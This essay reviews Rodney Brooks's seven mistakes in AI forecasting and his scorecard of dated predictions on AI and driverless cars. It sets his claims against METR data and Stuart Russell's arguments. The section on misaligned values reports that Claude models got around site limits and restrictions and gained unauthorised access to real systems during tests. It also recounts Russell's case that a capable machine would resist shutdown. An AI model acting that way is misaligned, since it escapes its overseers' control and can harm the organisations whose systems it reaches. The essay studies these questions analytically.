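# Rodney Brooks's predictions scorecard and his "Seven Deadly Sins" of AI forecasting

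## What seven mistakes does Brooks say people make about the future of AI?

Rodney Brooks is an Australian-born roboticist and a former director of the artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In September 2017 he published an essay on seven mistakes people make when they predict the future of AI. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions, with dates, about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and he has graded them every January since. His early research was on behaviour-based robots, which respond directly to their sensors instead of first building a detailed model of the world and planning from it. MIT CSAIL's *Rodney Brooks*, a biography on the laboratory's website, lists his companies: iRobot, known for the Roomba vacuum cleaner, then Rethink Robotics, and now Robust AI, where he is chief technology officer. Robust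 AI makes mobile robots for warehouses and factories, so Brooks has a commercial interest in robots that are not humanoids. He has also built humanoids. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, dates his first to 1992 and says Rethink delivered thousands of robots with a humanoid upper body to factories.

The essay responded to two news stories that Brooks noted on 2 September 2017, both from the previous 48 hours. In the *New York Times*, Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, argued against the fear that AI threatens humanity's existence. MarketWatch, a financial news site, ran a story saying that robots would take half of today's jobs in 10 to 20 years. Its chart seemed to show the number of American grounds and maintenance workers falling from a million to 50,000. Brooks said that no robots were doing such work at the time. He posted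 "The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI" on his blog on 7 September, and *MIT Technology Review* published a shorter version on 6 October. The blog version marks which mistakes most undermine each of four scenarios, ranging from human-like general AI to machines that set out to destroy people.

### Overestimating and underestimating

Roy Amara, a futurist who co-founded the Institute for the Future in Palo Alto, held that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate what it will do in the long run. Brooks illustrates this with the Global Positioning System (GPS). The United States began launching the satellites in 1978 so that its forces could place bombs precisely. They first used the system that way in the 1991 Gulf War, but many in the military distrusted it through the 1990s, and the programme repeatedly came close to cancellation. By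 2017 GPS had uses that its original designers had not planned for, such as letting Brooks's watch record which side of the street he had run along and helping to keep the American electricity grid synchronised.

Brooks says AI was the overestimated new technology in the 1960s and the 1980s, and again in 2017. He also grants that people probably underestimate it in the long term. The only remaining dispute is how long the long term is. Amara's law doesn't specify this, so anyone can make almost any outcome fit the law by moving the boundary between the short run and the long run. Brooks uses his other six mistakes to argue that the boundary is further off than most people think.

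### Imagining magic

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke observed that a sufficiently advanced technology looks like magic. Brooks imagines a time machine that brings Isaac Newton to the chapel of Trinity College, Cambridge, where someone hands him an iPhone. Newton watches a film of the English countryside, hears church music he knows, and zooms in on his own annotated copy of the *Principia*. Although he had split white light with a prism, he could not explain the device, so he could not guess its limits. He might assume that it would shine for ever, since prisms work for ever and he had no notion of a battery, and he might wonder whether it could turn lead into gold.

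Brooks meets the same reasoning when he debates future AI. People tell him that he does not understand how powerful it will be, which no observation could refute. He is right that this is no argument, but his Newton story shows that someone who cannot see how a machine works will miss some of its powers as well as its limits. Brooks asks whether Newton would guess that the phone let him talk to people anywhere in the world, and Newton surely would not. Not knowing how a machine works is therefore a reason for wide uncertainty more than for low expectations. Brooks partly concedes this when he quotes another of Clarke's laws, that an elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong, and says he should probably be wary of it himself.

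### Performance and competence

People can usually judge one another's abilities well from small samples. A stranger in a foreign city who gives clear directions can probably also explain how to pay on the bus. It is a mistake to judge machines the same way. In 2017 software could label a photograph as people playing Frisbee in a park, but it could do nothing beyond labeling photographs. A person who gave the same label would also know what shape a Frisbee is, roughly how far people can throw one, and whether a three-month-old can play.

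A 2026 chatbot answers all those questions easily, so the example has dated. The warning has lasted better, because current systems are still uneven in ways that would be strange in a person. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported OpenAI's figures for AI agents doing the kind of work OpenAI does. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and completed 46% of research tasks lasting several hours without help. But they failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running finished models), which someone judging them as they would a human engineer would not have expected from the checks alone.

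### Suitcase words

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, used "suitcase word" for a word with many meanings. Brooks gives "learning" as an example. Learning to use chopsticks is a very different experience from learning a tune, and learning to write code is different again from learning one's way around a city. People who hear that a machine has learned something tend to picture a person picking up a new subject. Brooks objected in 2017 that engineers had to prepare the data, write special code to process it and design a learning structure for each new problem.

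Brooks's earlier essay "Machine Learning Explained" shows how little the word "learning" can mean. In 1960 Donald Michie, a wartime codebreaker then teaching surgical science in Edinburgh, built a player of noughts and crosses out of 304 matchboxes. Each box stood for one position on the board and held coloured beads, with a colour for each free square. An operator drew a bead without looking, and its colour decided the move. After a loss, the operator threw away the beads drawn during the game. After a draw, the operator put each bead back with one more of its colour, and after a win with three more. This made good moves more likely, so the boxes played better over time. The method is called reinforcement learning, and AI companies still use it, but there is no reason to expect the matchboxes to learn chess as well.

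Part of this complaint is out of date because of large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A single model can now work on tax questions or computer code from plain instructions, without a new design for each. Brooks's more general point was that researchers had described AI with verbs that mean much more when applied to people. He lists 22 of them, including "reason", "understand" and "hallucinate", and reports on AI in 2026 still use nearly all of them.

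### Exponentials

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would double every year. He had four data points and looked only ten years ahead. The trend lasted fifty years, although the doubling time stretched from one year to more than two. Brooks explains why it could last so long. A digital circuit needs only to register whether a charge is present, and the answer stays the same when engineers halve the number of electrons, and halve it again, until quantum effects take over. He then gives three ways in which an exponential can fail:

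1. The halving or doubling reaches a physical limit.
2. Customers stop wanting more, so nobody pays for the next step.
3. The process was never exponential in the first place.

His example of lost demand comes from his years of raising research money at MIT. He used to show sponsors how the storage in a $400 iPod had doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. Ten more doublings would have given about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the best iPhone that year had 256 gigabytes. Once an iPod could hold any reasonable person's music collection, buyers had little use for a bigger one. Brooks had been something of an exponentialist himself. His 2004 columns for *MIT Technology Review* include "The Other Exponentials", about technologies that improve extremely fast, and "The Robots Are Here", whose summary says robots will soon be "as pervasive as the Web".

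He assigned AI to the third kind of failure. Deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered neural networks, took thirty years to develop and surprised the field. He called it "an isolated event". He said more such events might come, but no law determined how often, because AI research had no underlying physical process, like the shrinking of components, to drive it.

The nonprofit METR has since produced a curve that can test this. It records how long people with the right expertise take to do a set of mostly software tasks, then gives the same tasks to AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model should succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since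 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months and the best public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours. If that pace, roughly tenfold growth a year, continued, models would reach 2,000 hours, about one person's working year, in the autumn of 2028.

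Brooks gives reasons why such a curve might end, such as a physical limit or saturated demand, but no date. Someone who had used those reasons to predict the end of Moore's law in 1975, when Moore's own extrapolation ran out, would have been forty years early. A physical limit is easy to imagine for AI, since Brooks noted in January 2026 that training a new model costs billions of dollars and requires major investment in electricity generation. Saturated demand is harder to picture, because there is no obvious point at which an employer has enough finished work, as a listener has enough storage once a device holds their whole music collection.

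Brooks's preferred diagnosis, that AI progress was never exponential, has held up worst. Seven years of doubling, at an increasing rate, do not look like one isolated event. AI's help with research may now also be driving the trend. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of such help. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stressed that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. The estimate is uncertain, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published that September, was more guarded. It reported that the company's researchers were writing code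 and running experiments faster, but that other bottlenecks would probably keep overall progress from speeding up as much.

Brooks has a stronger case on the question of what exactly has been doubling. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, and one plausible kind of error shifted them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with figures for real work inside two AI companies, at the stricter standard of 80% success. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's, and the gap was growing.

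Tasks that call for judgment also lag. Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Even on this work, the newest models had moved in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". Lewis (2026) raises a more basic doubt in *General capability*, arguing that AI capability has no scale on which one step up always means the same amount of improvement. Hours of human work do have such a scale, so METR can say that the hours double, but its chart cannot show whether ability doubles with them.

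Brooks has since also cautioned that a true exponential may start very far from its goal. In the January 2026 scorecard, he notes that quantum computers factored a 4-bit number in 2001 and a 35-bit number by late 2024, which is 31 doublings in 23 years. Commercial encryption uses numbers of at least 1,024 bits. He says reaching that size could take another 500 years, though his own figures imply more than 700. AI time horizons, by contrast, are only six or seven doublings from a year-long task.

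### Hollywood scenarios

Science-fiction films often change one thing and leave the rest of the world as it is. In *Bicentennial Man*, a walking, talking robot serves breakfast to a man reading a printed newspaper. In *Blade Runner*, an example Brooks credits to the writer Tim Harford, the detective uses a coin-operated pay phone to call a robot that is almost indistinguishable from a human. Brooks thinks many forecasters make the same error when they imagine a superintelligent machine arriving in today's world. Long before anyone can build one, he argues, people will have lived with many less capable machines and adapted both the machines and their surroundings. He jokes that annoying and grumpy machines will come first, then belligerent ones, then murderous ones.

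People can learn from the annoying machines only if a few years pass before the belligerent ones arrive. Brooks assumes they will have those years, but a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months makes that less certain than it seemed in 2017.

### Speed of deployment

The seventh mistake Brooks describes is expecting everything else to change as quickly as software. In 2017, Facebook released new features almost hourly. It could do this because another copy of a program costs next to nothing and engineers can withdraw a faulty feature at once. Hardware stays in use much longer. Many of the cars people were buying that year would still be on the road in 2040, and the US Air Force was still flying B-52 bombers, the last of which left the factory in 1963. Brooks regularly saw factory computers running Windows 3.0, released in 1990. Even brand-new factories relied on programmable logic controllers,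 which were introduced in 1968 to replace electromechanical relays and which technicians still program as if they were wiring relays together. Tesla was advertising for such technicians while Brooks was writing. A major manufacturer of the equipment had told him that it aimed for three software upgrades every twenty years.

Brooks's main AI example was the self-driving car. In 1987 Ernst Dickmanns and his team in Munich built a van that drove itself for 20 kilometres on a public freeway at 90 kilometres per hour. Thirty years later, no company had deployed such vehicles. Brooks thought real deployment could well take four, five or six decades from that first drive, or until at least 2027. He concluded that almost all innovations in robotics and AI take far longer to spread than people inside or outside the field imagine.

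For AI as software, ChatGPT is a large counterexample to Brooks's conclusion about almost all AI. OpenAI counted 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, less than four years after it released the chatbot. This spread does fit what Brooks wrote about how little it costs to copy software, since the users already owned the phones and computers they needed. Businesses have moved more slowly. According to Census Bureau survey figures that *Fortune* reported in December 2026, a quarter of US businesses use AI, though the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. While a person can try a chatbot in a minute, a company has to decide who checks the output and what happens to the old procedure, which is the kind of friction Brooks had seen on factory floors.

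In August 2026 he refined the argument. He had returned to the subject in an April 2025 post, "Deployment at scale takes decades", and his January 2026 scorecard distinguished four speeds of change. Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, puts lengths to most of them:

| Time scale | How long, according to Brooks | His examples |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 10 to 20 years for an idea to reach solid laboratory demonstrations, sometimes much longer | Neural networks, from a first model of the neuron in 1943 to LLMs |
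| Hype | Often very fast, with no fixed length | "AI agents", absent from San Francisco bus advertisements in mid-2025 and on most of them a year later |
| Deployment at scale | Typically 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | Linux, begun in 1991 and adopted by Microsoft in 2012 |
| Change across the economy | More than 50 years of continuous deployment | Electricity in the home, shipping containers |

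In Brooks's view, the mistake is to infer how fast businesses will adopt AI from how fast the research improves. He allows that once an idea works in the laboratory, major improvements may arrive every six months or so, in what he calls a gold rush. He can therefore accept a steep curve like METR's and still deny that it shows how soon companies will reorganise their work. This argument is better than the one he made in 2017 because it no longer requires AI research to be slow. It also commits him to a twenty-year schedule for software, which looks too long for use by individuals but could still prove right for businesses. A quarter of firms using AI after four years is, if anything, ahead of that schedule, but those firms have not necessarily rebuilt anything around it.

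One reader commented on the essay to ask whether the cycles were getting shorter, so that generative AI might take perhaps ten years instead of the 20 to 50 that older technologies had needed. Brooks replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake, that people had made it about every technology he had listed, and that the question showed a will to believe. He did not mention how many people already used LLMs or how quickly earlier software had reached its first billion users.

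## Why does Brooks reject fears of superintelligent AI?

Brooks wrote his 2017 essay partly to answer people who fear that AI will become more intelligent than humans and escape their control. He objects to predictions of four scenarios: artificial general intelligence (AGI), the Singularity, machines whose values differ from ours, and machines that set out to destroy us. He thinks AGI is possible but very far off, and that the Singularity depends on programs nobody was close to writing. He dismisses the two scenarios about dangerous machines outright. The shorter version in *MIT Technology Review* is blunter than the blog version. Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make* (2017) reproduces a passage in which Brooks counts the Singularity and hostile AI among "things that are not going to happen". The blog uses the same phrase but doesn't list what it refers to.

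### Artificial general intelligence

Brooks uses AGI to mean autonomous agents that operate much like beings in the world. Building them has always been his motive for working on robots, and he says he would never have started if he had thought it impossible. But he suggests that people may not be clever enough to work out how, and he expects AGI to take much longer than most commentators do. In 2017 he thought AGI research was still mostly stuck on problems with reasoning and common sense that were at least fifty years old.

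Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the leading AI textbook, has a reply that does not depend on when AGI arrives. He answered several sceptics in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article based on one of its chapters, he imagines that astronomers detect a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069. Nobody would wait until 2068 to start on a defence, because nobody knows how long the work would take. A distant AGI is therefore reassuring only if making it safe takes less time than building it, and Brooks does not estimate how long the safety work would take.

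The evidence about common sense has also changed, since LLMs now answer everyday questions like Brooks's about Frisbees. But a chatbot doesn't meet Brooks's definition, which requires an agent that looks after itself in the physical world. He later predicted when machines would have the abilities of a mouse, a dog and a child.

In April 2018 Brooks went after the groups that said they were working on AGI. His essay "The Origins of 'Artificial Intelligence'" complains that the new name had led journalists to think a push for human-level AI had only just begun, when thousands of researchers had been at it for 62 years. He went through the groups' publications:

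- A journal of AGI had published 47 papers in about ten years, none of them about a system that showed intelligence in any meaningful way.
- An annual AGI conference had about 20 papers a year, none of them close to engineering.
- A research institute in the San Francisco Bay Area, which worked on the mathematics of making AGI safe, had produced 93 items since 2001. Brooks classed 36 of them as predictions of when AGI would arrive, including all ten of its journal papers, and the other 57 as theory that nobody else had used.
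- A company in Eastern Europe promised AGI within ten years. By Brooks's reading of its website, it had no idea how to build it.

For comparison, Brooks described computer vision, which has at least four major conferences a year and half a dozen major journals. The journal he co-founded in 1987 had published 2,080 articles. He told journalists not to dare come back in ten years and ask where the promised AGI was, because it was not coming any time soon.

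Brooks chose the wrong groups to assess, though his counts may be fair to the ones he chose. The essay discusses neither OpenAI nor DeepMind, which both had AGI as their stated goal and had far more money. OpenAI published a charter about AGI that same month, and in June 2018 it released the first of its GPT language models. Brooks wrote that the field was "not at any sudden inflection point", which now looks like a poor reading of 2018. He also judged the Bay Area institute by the wrong standard, criticising it for contributing little progress towards AGI although, by his own description, it was trying to make AGI safe. The ten years end in April 2028.

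### The Singularity

In Brooks's account, the Singularity begins when an AI system with its own goals becomes better at AI research than people. It then improves itself, on ever faster computers, until nobody can predict what the world will be like. He compares belief in this to a religion, because some believers hope to live forever by uploading their minds. To show how far away it was, he described the state of research on programs that understand code and on simulated brains.

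Brooks wrote that no program could understand one page of computer code as well as a student could after a month of a first programming class. This is no longer true. Public AI models now complete some software tasks that take skilled people many hours, and Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that the models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Brooks could still say that "understand" is one of his suitcase words, and that a model does not understand code in the way a student does. But he was comparing programs with a beginner, and current models can easily do the exercises a teacher would use to check a beginner's understanding, such as predicting what a program will print or finding the mistake in it.

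His other example was *C. elegans*, a tiny worm with 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections between them. Biologists had known its full wiring diagram for some thirty years and hundreds of people had studied it, yet the OpenWorm project said it was not yet halfway to simulating the animal from the bottom up. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons, so Brooks suggested that uploading a human mind was still a couple of centuries away. This is a good argument against uploading, but it has little bearing on whether AI can do AI research, because the models that now write code were not built by copying a brain neuron by neuron.

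The best evidence on AI doing AI research comes from METR, which found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR's staff, who took no payment, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

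Other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

AI's share of the speed-up is harder to estimate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. On a simple reading, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without it. METR also cautions that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

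This undermines Brooks's reason for dismissing the Singularity, but it does not show that one has begun. He had argued that programs were a long way from being able to do AI research, and nine years later they seem to account for a large part of one leading company's progress. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year ago, but METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks. Working steadily at double the speed would not be a takeoff either, because a takeoff requires each improvement to speed up the next enough to keep the pace rising. Comparing two periods cannot show whether this is happening.

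However, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for this kind of risk, though it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

### Misaligned values

Brooks accepts a mild version of this problem. After he buys an airline ticket, web pages show him adverts for tickets to the same city, which he blames on poorly designed advertising software. He rejects the extreme version. In its best-known example, someone gives a very capable machine the single goal of making as many paper clips as possible, and it starts converting everything it can reach into paper clips.

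Brooks quotes this example from an author he leaves anonymous "as an act of generosity". He says the author often calls for research into mathematical proofs that an AI system's goals match ours. That sounds like Russell, who gave a talk on the subject, *Provably Beneficial AI*, in January 2017 (Russell, 2017). Brooks argues that the program in the example could never exist, because any machine clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of the goals people had set it would understand the problems it was causing them.

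Russell replies to Brooks by name, quoting this argument and calling it the most explicit critique of the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Russell illustrates the thesis with a self-driving car. Making it a better driver will not cause it to refuse to go to addresses that are divisible by 17. In Brooks's scenario, Russell argues, if the best way to reach the goal causes problems for people, whoever set the goal must have left out something that people value. The machine may know that people object, but its goal gives it no reason to care. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) notes that Russell's case in this part of the book needs only steady progress until machines are more intelligent than people, not the sudden leap in AI's abilities that Bostrom's more dramatic scenarios require.

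Russell has the better argument here, because understanding that an action will hurt someone is different from wanting to avoid it. A con artist, for example, has to understand victims well to cheat them. Brooks's position is more plausible as a claim about engineering, that people would notice and correct many smaller failures before anyone could build such a machine. Russell's picture of a machine with one fixed goal also fits current LLMs poorly. Companies train them on human writing and then on how to respond to requests, so a model asked for paper clips will normally understand that the person wants a modest number, although that doesn't guarantee it will act on that understanding.

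Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) has some evidence on this. In October the company described four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
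- using link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool Claude uses to fetch web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

A month earlier, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) had described more serious cases. Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems on four occasions, all during tests of hacking ability. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but someone had mistakenly connected the test to the open internet.

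These cases are limited evidence against Brooks's claim. He thought that a machine with the skill to do serious damage would also know what damage it was doing. In the hacking tests, Claude had the skill to break into real systems, but its instructions were wrong about where it was. If it believed them, it had the combination of skill and ignorance that Brooks ruled out, though on a very small scale. The October cases are closer to Russell's point, because Claude got around limits on what it was supposed to do. Neither report describes anything like an attempt to subvert society, and bad instructions or poor judgment might explain most of what happened without any goal that conflicts with human ones.

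The four cases also fit Brooks's forecast that merely annoying machines will arrive first and people will learn from them. Anthropic did learn from these cases, and a search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. But people cannot adapt to failures they have not noticed, and Anthropic's first search missed one of the four, which dated from January 2026 and came to light only in August.

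Brooks also called the paper-clip story a "nutty fantasy" because, he argued, factories are so slow to rewire that people will stay involved for decades. That would slow a machine that needed to take over factories, but it is less of an obstacle to one that does its damage through websites and other people's computers, as Claude did in these incidents.

### Proofs and horses

Brooks calls a mathematical proof that AI is safe "a vain hope". He says that large teams working for years cannot prove that hackers will be unable to breach even a 1,000-line program, so nobody will prove very much about large AI systems.

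The first half of this was already too pessimistic. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues at NICTA, an Australian research centre, wrote an exact specification for seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C, and used proof-checking software to show that the code always follows it. A kernel is the core program that controls a computer's memory and decides what other programs may do. The proof rules out several kinds of flaw that hackers exploit, such as buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. Later proofs showed that the kernel, when set up correctly, stops one program from changing or reading another's data without permission. The original work took about 20 person-years, so Brooks was right about the effort.

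The proof does not make a computer unhackable. It depends on the processor working as specified, and it does not cover information leaked through the timing of operations. In January 2018, four months after Brooks's essay, researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two processor flaws that let programs read data they should not, even when the software has no bugs. The proof also does not show that other programs on the machine are safe or that the specification describes the right behavior.

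That last gap matters most for AI. Engineers can specify exactly what a kernel should do with a block of memory, but nobody has exactly specified what it means to do what people want. An LLM's behaviour also comes from billions of numbers learned in training, none of which an engineer chose for a stated purpose. Brooks's pessimism is therefore much better founded for large AI systems than for his 1,000-line program.

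Russell wants a different kind of proof, about how a machine should treat its instructions. Slate Star Codex explains that the machine would take a command as evidence of what the person wants, not as a complete description of it. If it is unsure whether "make paper clips" means bending one metal rod or turning the whole world into paper clips, it asks. If the person reaches for the off switch, the machine takes this as evidence that it is doing something wrong and lets the person turn it off.

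The difficulty is choosing what the machine should assume at the start. If someone values a paper clip at 80 cents on weekends and 12 cents on weekdays, a machine whose assumptions don't allow for the day to matter will never learn this, however much it observes. But a machine that allows for every possibility will never learn anything general. Russell admits that no working system solves this problem. A theorem of this kind would show that a design is safe if its assumptions about people are right, which falls well short of guaranteeing that a real product is safe.

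Brooks also argues that people may not need proofs. For thousands of years they lived and worked with horses, which are much stronger than people and have their own desires, and "we had not a single theorem about horses". He has a point, since people also trust bridges and medicines that nobody has mathematically proved safe. But people could manage horses because people are more intelligent than horses. Russell's comparison with chimpanzees fits better. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than we do, yet they survive only because we allow it. People would be in the position of the chimpanzees or the horses if machines were superintelligent.

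### Machines that want to destroy people

In the last scenario Brooks considers, machines actively dislike humans and decide to get rid of them. He calls this "even wronger" than misaligned values and traces it to films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Colossus: The Forbin Project*. He does not discuss military robots, which he considers a separate issue that people often confuse with this one.

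Russell does not defend the films either, but he argues that a machine can endanger people without disliking them. Whatever its goal, it will fail if someone switches it off, so a sufficiently intelligent machine will take steps to prevent that. For similar reasons, it will try to acquire resources. If so, Brooks could be right that nobody will build a machine that hates us, and the machines people do build could still be dangerous.

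### Has Brooks changed his mind?

There is no sign that Brooks has changed his mind, although his more recent statements are about jobs and the pace of adoption, not human survival. In December 2017 he challenged people who wanted to control AI to propose an explicit law and say how it would make the world safer, since he had not seen anyone do so. Legislators have since written several such laws, including the European Union's AI Act of 2024, but it is still unclear whether these laws make anyone safer from superintelligent AI.

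Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes a list by Brooks of things the world is "not on the verge of", including the end of coding as a job and the replacement of scientists with AI programs. These claims are easier to defend than what he wrote in 2017. They are compatible with METR's findings at Anthropic, because AI can double the pace of research while the researchers all keep their jobs. But they are also much weaker. In 2017 he could say that no program understood a page of code, and a reader who accepted this had good reason not to worry about programs that improve themselves.

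## How does the scorecard work, and how have the self-driving car predictions done?

Brooks set out his January 2018 predictions in three tables, one for each field. He thought nobody held pundits to account for wild forecasts, so he promised to review his own every New Year's Day until 2050, just after his 95th birthday.

### The rules

Brooks uses three labels. NET (no earlier than) 2028 means an event will not happen before 2028. BY 2031 means it will have happened by the end of 2031. NIML (not in my lifetime) means it will not happen before 2050. Some predictions combine a NET and a BY date to give a window.

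Brooks chose his dates by asking how much of a technology already existed. He called electric cars and reusable rockets easy, because engineers had decades of experience with most of the parts, and flying cars hard. He put anything that nobody had shown working in a laboratory "a long, long way off", and thought technologies with only prototypes were not much closer. He admitted that this method could still be too optimistic. It would have led him to expect that IPv6, a 1996 replacement for the internet's addressing system, would be universal by about 2010, but at the end of 2017 it carried little more than 20% of even the types of traffic that used it most. For driverless cars, his milestones also required "viable sustainable businesses", not demonstrations.

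Each January, Brooks colours the dates he can judge: green for accurate, red for too pessimistic and blue for too optimistic (Brooks, 2020). He also reserved a paler blue for NET dates that he got right but whose events still had not happened years later. Brooks (2025) added "hemming and hawing" for events that seem to have happened but not in the form that was promised, usually because people are helping out of sight. This label is not neutral, as he wrote in July 2026 that in such cases he does "want to claim accuracy".

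In that July post, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), Brooks also retired the long tables, which had gained a column of comments over eight years. He graded seven predictions dated 2026 to 2028 early because he thought their results were already certain. This left 19 open, five of them NIML. He will still write every January, but will mention a 2018 prediction only when its date comes up. He will also review five newer predictions about the decade to 2036, none of which has a specific date within that decade. In the one about cars, he predicts that Waymo and Zoox, the driverless taxi companies of Google's parent Alphabet and of Amazon, will decide whether self-driving cars succeed in the United States.

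Brooks says he has never changed the wording or dates of the original predictions, but one date did change. The original post and the scorecards up to January 2021 list the first driverless taxi service as NET 2022, while those from January 2022 onwards list it as NET 2021. This looks like a copying error, since he waited until January 2022 to grade the prediction, as the original date required.

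### Driverless taxis

Seven of the 18 predictions about cars concern driverless taxis or streets reserved for driverless cars:

| Prediction | Date | Brooks's verdict by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First driverless taxi service in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | NET 2022 | Accurate |
| Such services in 10 major US cities, with cars that people drive at other times | NET 2025 | Had not happened by 2025; he now thinks it unlikely before 2050 |
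| Such a service in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Accurate, graded early |
| A major city bans parking and human drivers from a sizeable area | NET 2027, BY 2031 | NET accurate, graded early; BY "in grave danger" |
| Driverless taxi with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off in a major US city | NET 2032 | Hemming and hawing |
| Driverless taxis on all streets of Cambridgeport, Massachusetts, and Greenwich Village, New York | NET 2035 | Open |
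| Most US cities have such bans in most of their downtown | NET 2045 | Open |

Several of these verdicts depend on what "driverless" means. In January 2019 Brooks said that a service would count only if no human was in the car "or even operating it remotely". Later that year, Waymo began carrying passengers without a driver in the Phoenix suburb of Chandler, and it opened the service to the public in October 2020. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, Brooks (2021) refused to count it because the cars still had remote overseers. He had earlier objected that few Americans would think of Chandler as a major city. In the 2021 post he also listed questions for reporters to ask, including whether a remote person could even stop the car or set a point for it to drive to.

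Brooks's own experience shows how hard it is for an outsider to apply this rule. In May 2022 he took three rides in one evening in San Francisco with Cruise, which General Motors owned. The car braked heavily near other traffic and made three right turns to avoid a left, and the service took about twice as long as a human driver would. Brooks (2023) still called the service "truly driverless" in *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* and congratulated Cruise. He took this back a year later because Cruise had admitted that people were intervening a few percent of the time.

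### One standard for 2032 and another for 2028

Brooks predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. He did not mark himself as too pessimistic, because remote staff help the cars when they get stuck. He also found Waymo less flexible than a human driver about where it stops, as it sometimes dropped him half a block from his house, even in the rain.

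In July 2026, by contrast, he loosened his criterion for the prediction about 50 cities. He said he had originally meant "really driverless", but would now count services like Waymo's, where a person can intervene remotely, though still not cars with a safety driver in the front. Waymo had been in five cities in 2025, and he expected it to reach ten in 2026. It would then have to grow fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong, so he marked the prediction accurate 18 months early.

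These standards are not consistent. Relaxing the definition for the 50-city prediction did make the test harder for him, since if Waymo cannot get remotely assisted taxis into 50 cities by then, nobody will have fully driverless ones there either. But he relaxed it where he expected to be right anyway and kept it strict where relaxing it would have made a prediction wrong. If he applied the looser standard throughout, the NET 2032 prediction would be wrong by eight years, but the other taxi verdicts would not change. The first-service prediction would still be right as long as Chandler does not count, because Cruise opened in San Francisco in 2022. The ten-city prediction would also be right, since Waymo was in only three cities at the start of 2025.

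Brooks had ruled out remote operation years before Waymo's San Francisco service existed, so he did not invent the rule to save this prediction. His original 2018 post also included a condition about viable businesses. In January 2026, he put Waymo's revenue at about $350 million a year, after it had raised $5.6 billion to expand. The business condition would be a better reason to withhold the point than remote assistance, because it was in the original post, but Brooks does not give it as his reason.

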